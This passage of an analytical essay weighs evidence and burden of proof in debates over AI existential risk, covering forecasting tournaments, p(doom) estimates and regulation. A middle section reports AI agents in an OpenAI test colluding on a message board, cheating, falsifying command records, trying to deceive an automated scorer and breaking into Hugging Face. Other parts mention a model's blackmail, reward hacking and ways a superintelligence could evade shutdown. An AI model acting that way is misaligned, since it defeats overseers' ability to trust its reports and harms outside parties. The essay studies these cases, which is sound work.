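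But the book's online appendix also presents bad behaviour as evidence for the theory. Barnett and colleagues quote cases from it, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a chatbot called Grok that described itself as "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares write that the list looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. If so, they must count the absence of such behaviour, including friendly answers, as at least some evidence against the theory. They can reasonably give a lapse more weight than a friendly answer, as in the third row of the table, because developers train these systems to behave well.

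Barnett and colleagues object that everything on the list is human rather than alien, since Hitler was a real person, and that such behaviour is rare. This is a good objection to the word "alien", but their alternative, a theory of "human drives", is also hard to refute. People have lied, cheated, blackmailed and exterminated one another, so almost any harm an AI system did would fit it. One of their readers on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster, probably out of selfishness, so whether a system's drives resemble ours matters less than whether people can keep it under control.

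Another reader there rejects the demand for observations, arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to rely partly on logical argument. The reader also complains that when researchers do produce the behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. That complaint is fair when a critic asks for signs of danger and then rejects every one offered. But an explanation of why a danger would stay hidden only keeps the lack of signs from lowering the odds of that danger, and isn't evidence that it exists.

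Some people who take the risk seriously accept much of the criticism. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a detailed reply to the essay, agrees that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems would be unfalsifiable. Its author thinks it is normal for pessimists in such a young field to offer very different arguments, and doesn't lower their own estimate of the risk much for that reason alone. But the disagreement makes the author wary of assigning a high probability to doom.

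A critic who says that AI will stay safe may also be making an untested prediction. Suppose two weather forecasters both predict sunshine until Thursday, but only one predicts a storm on Friday. A sunny Wednesday doesn't favour either forecast. Similarly, if people who warn of an AI catastrophe and their critics expected much the same behaviour from today's systems, that behaviour can't show which side is right about more powerful ones.

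### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some critics go further and treat the lack of evidence as reassuring. Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of this in 2023 and called it the "safe uncertainty fallacy". His counterexample was an enormous alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring.

A critic can still assign catastrophe a low prior probability because most new things don't kill everyone, but that argument depends on which reference class we put AI in, not on our ignorance about AI.

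Ignorance doesn't support the claim that doom is likely either. If we knew nothing about the starship, we couldn't say that it would probably attack. Someone who can't tell whether the risk from AI is 0.1% or 20%, and gives each figure an even chance, should act on the average, about 10%. If they are 95% sure of the lower figure, the average is 1.1%. Because they are uncertain, they can't treat 0.1% as established, but they still need a reason for how they weight the two figures.

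### Models that leave out the danger

People might look to theory to settle the question without waiting for dangerous machines. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a formal model would need to include, but take no side on whether the danger is real. They start from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "extinction-level" version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction.

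The argument they examine for this hypothesis has three premises. People will describe what they value imperfectly. A machine with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources, which would kill us if it went far enough. A sufficiently powerful machine could get round any restriction people placed on it.

They explain the difficulty with a rocket. Alice has aimed hers straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument, however exact its other figures are. A model that tests the argument about AI likewise has to contain the things on which the argument depends:

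- What people care about has to be built up from simpler parts, so a model where the machine just chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" won't do.
- The machine must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcome has to represent human extinction.
- The machine needs a possible way round its restrictions, such as manipulating others, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

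Familiar test environments leave out some of the necessary features. In a boat-racing game used to study AI, the boat can crash, but nothing represents human extinction. The real world contains all of them but is far too complicated for anyone to work out a machine's best strategy in it. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model with all the necessary features would be very hard to analyse. Experiments might require building the powerful systems people are worried about. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

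If they are right, a simple model in which nothing goes wrong is not evidence of safety, just as the stationary Moon was not evidence that Alice would hit it, and a model in which the machine chooses "harm" is not evidence of danger either. A claimant who cites the paper as a reason to expect extinction is mistaken, because the paper argues that simple models can't test for the danger, not that a test has found it. Kovarik and colleagues also acknowledge that machines may never be able to pursue a goal to that extreme, and that researchers might learn something useful by splitting the question into parts that simpler models can handle.

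### Checkpoints on the way to catastrophe

Some critics have answered Andreessen's question about the danger zone. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*, call extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely, partly because AI would have to pass several visible checkpoints first. They get these from the ways in which one species has wiped out another:

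- Competition for resources: AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without us only if people had automated everything from mining to chip factories.
- Hunting: AI can't hunt us, but it could kill huge numbers of people if governments gave it autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.
- Changing the environment: AI could use far more energy only if people built many more data centres and power stations.

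People could intervene at each checkpoint, so Richards and colleagues say that "we will know in advance" when the risk is becoming more credible. They give the warning signs a high probability if the danger is real, which makes the absence of those signs reassuring. If a government did give an AI system control of such weapons, Richards and colleagues would therefore have to take the danger much more seriously, and they say that people should then do everything they can to stop it.

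Barnett and colleagues also expect signs to come early enough to be useful. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off, but not powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't help, because people would get only one try with a system strong enough to kill them. They compare such systems to dragons, which might seem manageable while young but would roast their owners once they were all fully grown.

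Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. They doubt that the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into weapons systems, and store copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider the decision whether to build one a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. The danger could be hard to recognise, because AI models have gained abilities that nobody predicted and developers understand little about how the models work. Agreement could also be hard to reach, since no leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for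 in 2023.

Their objection to the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining superintelligence as far better than humans at virtually everything, including getting past safeguards. A machine only somewhat better than us might still need our power stations. More evidence supports their doubts about the earlier checkpoint. Even if people had a 90% chance of noticing the danger in time and a 50% chance of stopping once they noticed it, the checkpoint would work only 45% of the time.

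In the original essay, Richards and colleagues argue against planning for the distant future of AI because "the unknowns grow exponentially", yet they are confident about which steps must come before a disaster and that people will see them. If the future is as hard to predict as they say, AI might become dangerous by a route they haven't thought of.

### What the Hugging Face attack supports

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 lets both sides compare their expectations with a real event. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had given its agents tasks that required breaking into a piece of software and retrieving a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake,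 and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct code for any task. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read the records of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the code by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Hugging Face, however, said the intruders wanted the answers to the test, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. The first account is more convincing because Wijk and colleagues had the agents' recorded reasoning to work from.

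The records contain other troubling behaviour. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments for the others. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. When agents explained these falsifications in their reasoning, they were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and mostly studied a single week of activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

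How strongly the attack supports the claimants depends on whose prediction we compare with theirs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 40% chance of an incident like this by now if Häggström's step about motives is true. Someone who thought commercial pressure would keep AI systems obedient might have given it a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so the attack is strong evidence against that view. Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want, as one of the most plausible future risks. A critic with their outlook might have given such an incident a 25% chance. The ratio is then only 1.6, so the attack is weak evidence against that critic's view.

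The attack also fits the instrumental convergence thesis, since the agents sought access and information as means to a passing score. It gives little support to the idea of alien drives, because the agents were trying to pass a test and help their peers, and they pressured each other in a recognisably human way. It also does not show that AI systems seek lasting power, or that people could not recover from a larger attack.

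The claim that bad behaviour is rare needs more care after the July attack, because such behaviour may look rare when systems seldom get the opportunity. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and about 700 joined the attack, so at most a few per cent took part. But Wijk and colleagues found that of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, over 90% joined.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected something much milder, in which a few agents escaped separately and went looking for answers. She was wrong about the scale of the attack, the messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to help each other and their efforts to falsify records. A theory deserves credit only for what it made probable in advance, so claimants who shared her expectations can't say they predicted these details.

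Cotra now thinks the attack "feels like" more than half the way to an AI takeover, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier. No agreed scale exists for that distance, so her forecast is more useful. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that this could eventually grow into a takeover. This is the kind of dated prediction about earlier systems that Barnett and colleagues asked for. If nobody has found a hidden operation by the end of February 2027, her odds should fall, though perhaps not by much, because she also expects future agents to hide better.

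The attack is also relevant to the checkpoints argument. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier warnings. In May, agents used the same internal software in unexpected ways to communicate, and in early July they caused an outage in it. Richards and colleagues would expect such warnings, but these didn't lead anyone to prevent the attack, which is what worries Swoboda and colleagues. OpenAI adds that it had switched off certain safeguards for the test, and that those in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If that is correct, the attack is weaker evidence about those products than about OpenAI's research.

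### Later findings, and incidents nobody reported

Later work points to a more ordinary cause. The computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors examined how OpenAI had graded the test, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that couldn't solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat. Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the agents' behaviour. A grading rule can be corrected, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make AI safer by fixing problems as they appear.

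The same article describes a less reassuring Anthropic experiment. Researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and it then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. So correcting the grading in one test may not remove a habit a model learned in others.

Outsiders also have to allow for incidents they never hear about. On the day OpenAI published its report, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. California has since sued OpenAI. According to SGGP, the state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 cases public. No court has tested this allegation yet.

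If the public hears about only a third of incidents, hearing of none is much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of occurring if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chances that the public hears of it are then 20% and about 7%. Hearing nothing lowers the odds of danger by about 14%, whereas it would halve them if every incident were made public. A company that keeps incidents to itself therefore can't ask people to be reassured by a clean public record.

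Explaining why the agents behaved as they did would take more than complete records. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also recommends removing parts of the training data to see what changes. If models stopped attacking outside systems once developers removed the tasks that had rewarded cheating, the attack would look like a correctable fault in training. Continued attacks would give much stronger support to Häggström's step about motives.

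## How length, expertise and numbers put critics at a disadvantage

Anyone who wants to judge the Hugging Face attack for themselves has to read several long reports, and the attack is only one item in the case for catastrophe. Making a long case takes less work than checking it. Suppose a book makes 60 claims, each of which takes a minute to read and an hour to check. A reader can follow the whole argument in an hour, but checking it would take a week and a half of full-time work. The author can respond to a mistake in one claim by saying that the other 59 still stand, or say that nobody has answered him if the reader gives up.

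How much one mistake matters depends on how the claims fit together. Carlsmith's argument needs all six of its premises, so a critic can spend all her time on the weakest. If a book offers 60 separate reasons for the same conclusion, refuting one of them isn't enough. Critics can also make extra work for claimants, who may need pages to reply properly to someone who took a few seconds to call AI risk science fiction.

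### Gowers's layers

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes big public disputes as layers of argument. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to people when they first think about an issue. The next layer holds the common replies, the one above that holds replies to those replies, and so on. He finds it disheartening when someone who denies climate change repeats a bottom-layer argument whose answer anyone could find online in seconds.

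Gowers admits that until recently he doubted the risk of extinction from AI for first-layer reasons. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never appeared. He thinks this was probably because he had little to offer that would interest Yudkowsky. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He began reading seriously after Jacob Tsimerman, who wrote the taxonomy of disasters with Critch, invited him to advise a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. He remains very uncertain and isn't trying to convert anyone. He hopes only that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will realise that there are replies to those reasons, and that they need to answer those replies.

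We have already seen several layers of reply to his objection about wants. Claimants answer it with Russell's coffee-fetching robot, Grace answers the claimants with the thermostat, and both sides then argue over what the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do. None of these replies is foolish, and the latest one doesn't end the argument.

Gowers is right that a critic who stops at the first layer of argument hasn't refuted anything, but the number of layers doesn't show which side is correct. His comparison with climate change also makes the claimants' case look a little stronger than it is. The standard replies to climate deniers rest on measurements of temperature and carbon dioxide, whereas many of the standard replies about AI rest on further arguments.

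### More people looking on one side

A critic who takes Gowers's advice and starts reading will find far more written for the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe than against it. The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks this is partly a selection effect, because people have spent more effort looking for arguments for the claim than against it.

Suppose that every ten person-years of work produce, on average, one argument that looks convincing, whichever side the work supports and whichever side is right. If people have spent 500 person-years looking for reasons to worry and 20 looking for reasons not to, a reader will find about 50 convincing-looking arguments for worrying and 2 against. The reader would find the same imbalance if the danger were imaginary, so the imbalance is not evidence either way.

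People who think a danger is imaginary seldom devote their careers to it, so critics can be outnumbered among specialists even if everyone is honest. Few astronomers specialise in arguing that asteroids are harmless, but this does little harm because anyone with a telescope can check an asteroid's orbit. The imbalance does more harm where readers can't test the arguments and have to rely on how convincing they seem.

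The point applies to the number of arguments, not their quality. If one of the 50 arguments holds up under close inspection, it doesn't matter how much effort went into finding it. AI companies also have a lot of money and an obvious reason to look for reassuring arguments, so the imbalance may not last.

### When a layman may shrug

Readers who lack the time or training to find the flaw in an argument can sometimes reasonably refuse to be persuaded by it. Scott Alexander defends this in his 2013 Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them devastating. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him as well, and this continued for several more rounds.

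Alexander stopped being persuaded by Velikovsky after he read other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive, and their theories contradicted one another. For example, one explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis and another as a memory of a change in the Earth's orbit, and it can't be both. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

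He justifies this with the same arithmetic we used for evidence. Suppose true arguments in some field convince you 90% of the time and false ones 60% of the time. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and raises a probability of 1% to about 1.5%. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, being convinced gives you no reason to change your prior.

The arithmetic justifies only keeping one's prior. Alexander goes further when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that someone with a clever theory of the Bronze Age was right. A layman who starts with a 5% probability of an AI catastrophe and ignores every argument on both sides still puts the risk at 5%, far above the threshold for the research in our earlier example.

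AI also lacks the expert consensus that a layman can fall back on in ancient history. Hinton thinks the danger is serious and LeCun doesn't. A layman who finds Yudkowsky and Soares convincing, then finds Barnett and colleagues equally convincing, has learned, as Alexander did from reading cranks, that he can't rely on his own sense of which arguments are right, but he still doesn't know whom to trust instead.

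Alexander limits his own helplessness mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is also glad that some people never develop it, because only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A mathematician who publishes opinions about AI risk, or an official whose job is to advise on it, has less excuse for declining to evaluate the case for it than a busy shopkeeper does.

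### "Read the literature first"

Whether claimants can fairly ask a critic to read something before she argues further depends largely on what she has said and how much reading they demand. If she publishes an article arguing that AI can't be dangerous because it has no feelings, they can fairly give her two pages on instrumental convergence and expect her to address them before she repeats the claim. She has asserted something, and the reply is short and easy to find. Someone who says only that he isn't convinced has asserted much less, so claimants can fairly expect him to read less.

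The demand that critics read more before objecting becomes an evasion when it points to a whole body of work instead of the passage that answers the objection. An astrologer could require every doubter to study birth charts for ten years first, and few would ever qualify to object. It is also an evasion if a critic reads what she was told to read, raises an objection to it, and receives another reading list instead of an answer.

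Sometimes the critic has already done the reading. In an exchange under Chappell's *The basic argument for AI safety*, a commenter arguing with a sceptic concedes that most of the evidence he could offer is probably familiar to the sceptic already. They disagree about how to evaluate that evidence, so more reading is unlikely to resolve the dispute.

The commenters in the same exchange also disagree about how far to trust experts. The sceptic says we should judge the arguments, not the people who make them. The other commenter answers that everyone's judgement of arguments is fallible, so when credible people disagree with us we should move some way towards their view, even if we still think they are wrong. This is good advice if we can tell who is credible. A third commenter accepts it for climate scientists but notes that plenty of clever people have also spent years studying UFOs. He asks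 whether everyone else must give Hinduism at least a 1% chance of being true because so many professors are Hindus. The reply is that machines as intelligent as people wouldn't break any known law of physics, and that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are established scientists.

The AI researchers who warn of catastrophe are experts, but their expertise covers only part of the question. Understanding how neural networks learn helps them judge whether AI systems will acquire goals their developers didn't intend, but whether people could recover from a failure also depends on governments, armies and power grids. Sceptics add that AI companies would tell investors that human-level AI was close whether or not they believed it, so such statements are almost no evidence that they do. This is a reason to discount company forecasts, but it applies less to academics with nothing to sell.

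### Theories that explain away their critics

Some theories explain why people reject them. A psychoanalyst, for example, may take a patient's disagreement as a sign that the diagnosis is right, so that nothing the patient says can count against it. The philosopher Peter Suber called this behaviour "logical rudeness" in his 1987 essay *Logical rudeness*. According to the entry of the same name in the old wiki of the forum LessWrong, the main kind dismisses critics by applying a theory of error or insanity to them. Another kind treats their criticism as behaviour to explain instead of answer. In a passage quoted on LessWrong, Suber adds that such replies protect a theory's supporters from having to change their minds, but don't protect the theory from refutation.

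Claimants can offer an explanation of this sort. Gowers writes that part of him avoided thinking about extinction because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow, just as he had once avoided a book by Peter Singer that was said to turn its readers into vegetarians. He was being honest about himself, but a claimant who told every critic that they couldn't face the truth would be using his remark to avoid their arguments.

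Critics do the same when they dismiss warnings from AI companies' employees as marketing. The newsletter Big Technology answers that the warnings fail as marketing because they encourage politicians to call for pauses, which could reduce the companies' revenue and disrupt their plans to sell shares. It grants that people who speak out can get book deals and podcast appearances, but says this doesn't invalidate what they say.

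Sempere's selection effect and Alexander's helplessness also explain why people find arguments convincing. They are good reasons to be unimpressed by a large number of arguments, but a critic who offers them as her whole response to a particular argument is being rude in Suber's sense. Suber also warned against using the label to attack opponents, because a rude theory may still be true, and dismissing opponents as rude is another way of not answering them.

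In his own post *Logical Rudeness*, Yudkowsky uses the term more widely. One example is someone who defends a conclusion by appealing to a fact and, when a critic starts to undermine it, switches to a different defence without conceding anything. The critic has gained nothing and has to start again. Another example, on LessWrong, is a person who ignores the fossils biologists have found and demands a videotape of evolution. A critic who dismissed every laboratory finding about AI and asked to see a hostile superintelligence would be doing much the same.

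### What a p(doom) is based on

A stated probability reduces a long argument to a number that is quick to say and very hard to check. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask what such numbers are based on. They reissued it in October 2026 with a preface in which they say the latest estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask when the subject is AI because most of the probabilities we meet come from a tested method.

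They know of three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to count similar past cases, known as a reference class, as an insurer does when it prices a policy using the accidents of similar drivers. They grant that no reference class is perfect, and quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who found several for Greece's possible exit from the euro. But they think we can't learn anything from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

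Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining physics with past observations, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and superforecasters earned theirs on questions that resolve within about two years. The outcome of a single forecast can't establish a record either. A commenter on Chappell's post observes that if one person gives superintelligence a 0.002% chance of arriving in the next ten years and another gives it 2%, both can claim to have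 been right if it doesn't arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, where a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress. Big Technology goes further and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable".

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The criticism applies equally to low numbers. If no reference class, theory or record supports 10%, none supports 0.1% either, and a critic who moves from "nobody knows" to "probably negligible" commits the safe uncertainty fallacy. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible, but one could just as well ask for policies that would help even if the risk is high.

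Chappell makes a more general reply in an essay about charity. He argues that people who refuse to quantify something because they can't do it precisely end up leaving it out of their decisions, which amounts to valuing it at zero. A rough estimate may be wrong, but zero could be much further from the truth. He accepts that people can have practical reasons to distrust numbers, but objects to the idea that some things can't be compared at all.

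His reply is right about anyone who dismisses AI risk because nobody can measure it, but a person can reject a particular p(doom) without assuming the risk is zero. Suppose a minister believes only that the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 20%. The research in our example has a threshold of 0.1%, so she can fund it without choosing a number. The ban has a threshold of 10%, counting only its direct cost, so she can't decide on it from the range alone. If she rejects the ban, she is acting as if the risk is below 10%, not as if it is zero. Chappell is right that she can't avoid this judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that someone else's unexplained "15%" wouldn't help her make it, and Karnofsky's correction for unreliable estimates would give that figure very little weight.

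Stating a number does help critics in one way. If someone puts the risk at 15%, critics can ask which premises led to that figure and what would lower it to 5%, which is harder to do with a vague phrase like "a serious danger".

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. Between June and October 2022, it had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters predict risks from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, among other things. It paid them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that persuaded others. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser global catastrophe, the figures were 20% and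 9%. The groups differed most about AI, which superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament*, Alexander explains that the designers hoped experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge on good answers. The groups did not converge, and few participants changed their minds.

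Stubbornness may explain some of this, but the effort of checking arguments may too. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. He found other people's notes hard to follow, and feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such a complex subject and wished for calls.

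The numbers also have limits. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical of their fields. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that a p(doom) partly reflects a person's general outlook.

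The wording of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect among the participants, because most experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandfold effect would turn 6% into 0.006%.

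### The adversarial collaboration

In 2023 the institute tried a more intensive version with the 22 worried and sceptical participants whose estimates we have used throughout. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it in full. The worried group's median odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times after eight weeks of reading and discussion.

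The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or of contact with opposing views couldn't explain the participants' disagreement, because they had had plenty of both. Best of AI's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of his article, traces part of the disagreement to different worldviews about who bears the burden of proof. If so, the participants couldn't settle who bears that burden by exchanging evidence, because they needed to agree on that before they could agree on what the evidence showed.

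### How the forecasts turned out

Both studies are now history. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. AI progressed faster than either group had expected. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

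| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each of the four results was between two and four times as probable on the experts' view of how fast AI improves as on the superforecasters'. These likelihood ratios favour the experts' view, but less strongly than four independent results would, because a group that underestimates progress in mathematics will probably underestimate it in reading too.

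They also don't show that experts forecast better in general. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology too, and this made their forecasts less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rule of predicting that nothing would change.

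Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, which is the most important result for p(doom). It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using a forecasting record to justify an estimate of extinction. It also undermines a popular argument from critics, that the people with the best records give the lowest estimates. Superforecasters do give lower estimates, but their records on short-term questions are little reason to believe those estimates.

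The experts' forecasts of AI progress were too cautious on these four tests, so a critic can't simply treat them as the exaggerations of enthusiasts. But these are forecasts of capability, and an expert's error about when machines would win mathematics medals doesn't show whether that expert is right about people's ability to control them. The next large batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

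## Who must show what before a system is built or restricted

Companies will train many more AI models before the next tournament questions have answers, and governments have to decide in the meantime what to allow. The burden of proof may fall on a developer to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it, or on a government to justify a restriction before imposing it. Both burdens can apply at once, since a parliament can justify to its voters a law that requires companies to show that their products are safe. They conflict when developers can't show that a system is safe and governments can't justify restricting it, because the outcome then depends on whether systems are allowed or prohibited by default.

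Suppose developers propose 100 systems, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are dangerous, and investigators can correctly classify only 30% of each group. They approve 27 harmless systems and stop 3 dangerous ones, which leaves 70 unclassified. A rule that keeps each system switched off until someone shows that it is safe would deprive the public of 63 harmless systems, while a rule that allows each system until someone shows that it is dangerous would let through 7 dangerous ones. The stricter rule is better if a dangerous system does more than nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good. With better tests, the choice of rule would affect fewer systems.

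People on both sides present the rule they prefer as the ordinary one. Yampolskiy appeals to how we treat other products, while Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a core principle of liberal democracy. The security researcher Sean Heelan described a similar clash over OpenAI's training incidents in a post quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He says OpenAI assumes that its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training of its agents, must go ahead, and promises only to minimize incidents. He thinks the company should have to guarantee, before it trains at all, that it won't interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses.

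### The case for a burden on developers

Drug companies and aircraft makers already carry a burden of this kind. In the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An aircraft maker has to show that a new design meets the regulator's safety standards before airlines can carry passengers in it. If the evidence for a medicine is inconclusive, the company can't sell it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the medicine is harmful.

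One reason for this arrangement is that the company has the test results and the staff who understand the product. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write that many AI laboratories reveal too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify the laboratories' claims or establish who is liable for harm. If outsiders had to prove danger, a company could protect itself by keeping its records secret.

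A government could instead let the company go ahead and make it pay for any damage. The blogger thezvi would accept some damage from training if OpenAI could easily afford to pay for it and did, but not if the training might wreck the internet. But liability gives a company little reason to care about losses larger than everything it owns, and nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

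The comparison with medicines and aviation has limits. A drug company can test on a few volunteers first, and aviation standards draw on a century of crashes. An AI system can also do harm before release, as AI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would come too late to prevent such harm.

Yampolskiy also asks for far more than drug regulators do. He wants developers to show that their AI will be safe at every level of capability, however people customise it, and wherever and however long they use it. Drug companies don't have to show that their pills are safe at every dose. He then concedes that the best we can hope for is to show "some non-zero probability of safe behavior", a standard that even a very dangerous system could meet. A burden of proof that nobody can meet works as a ban, and anyone who proposes one should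 defend it as a ban, including its downsides.

The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, the prohibition would end only once two conditions were met: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

The consensus condition sets a standard of proof but leaves open who decides whether it has been met. Scientists as far apart as Hinton and LeCun would have to agree, or someone would have to decide how many dissenters a "broad" consensus can include. The condition of public buy-in concerns consent rather than safety, so the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that the organisers' own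 polling found 64% agreement with the Statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. If those figures are roughly right, developers don't currently have the public's consent.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban instead. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would cover systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans. Under the Statement, the prohibition would end if evidence convinced scientists and the public. No evidence of safety would lift a permanent ban, so developers would have no burden of proof they could meet.

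### The case for a burden on governments

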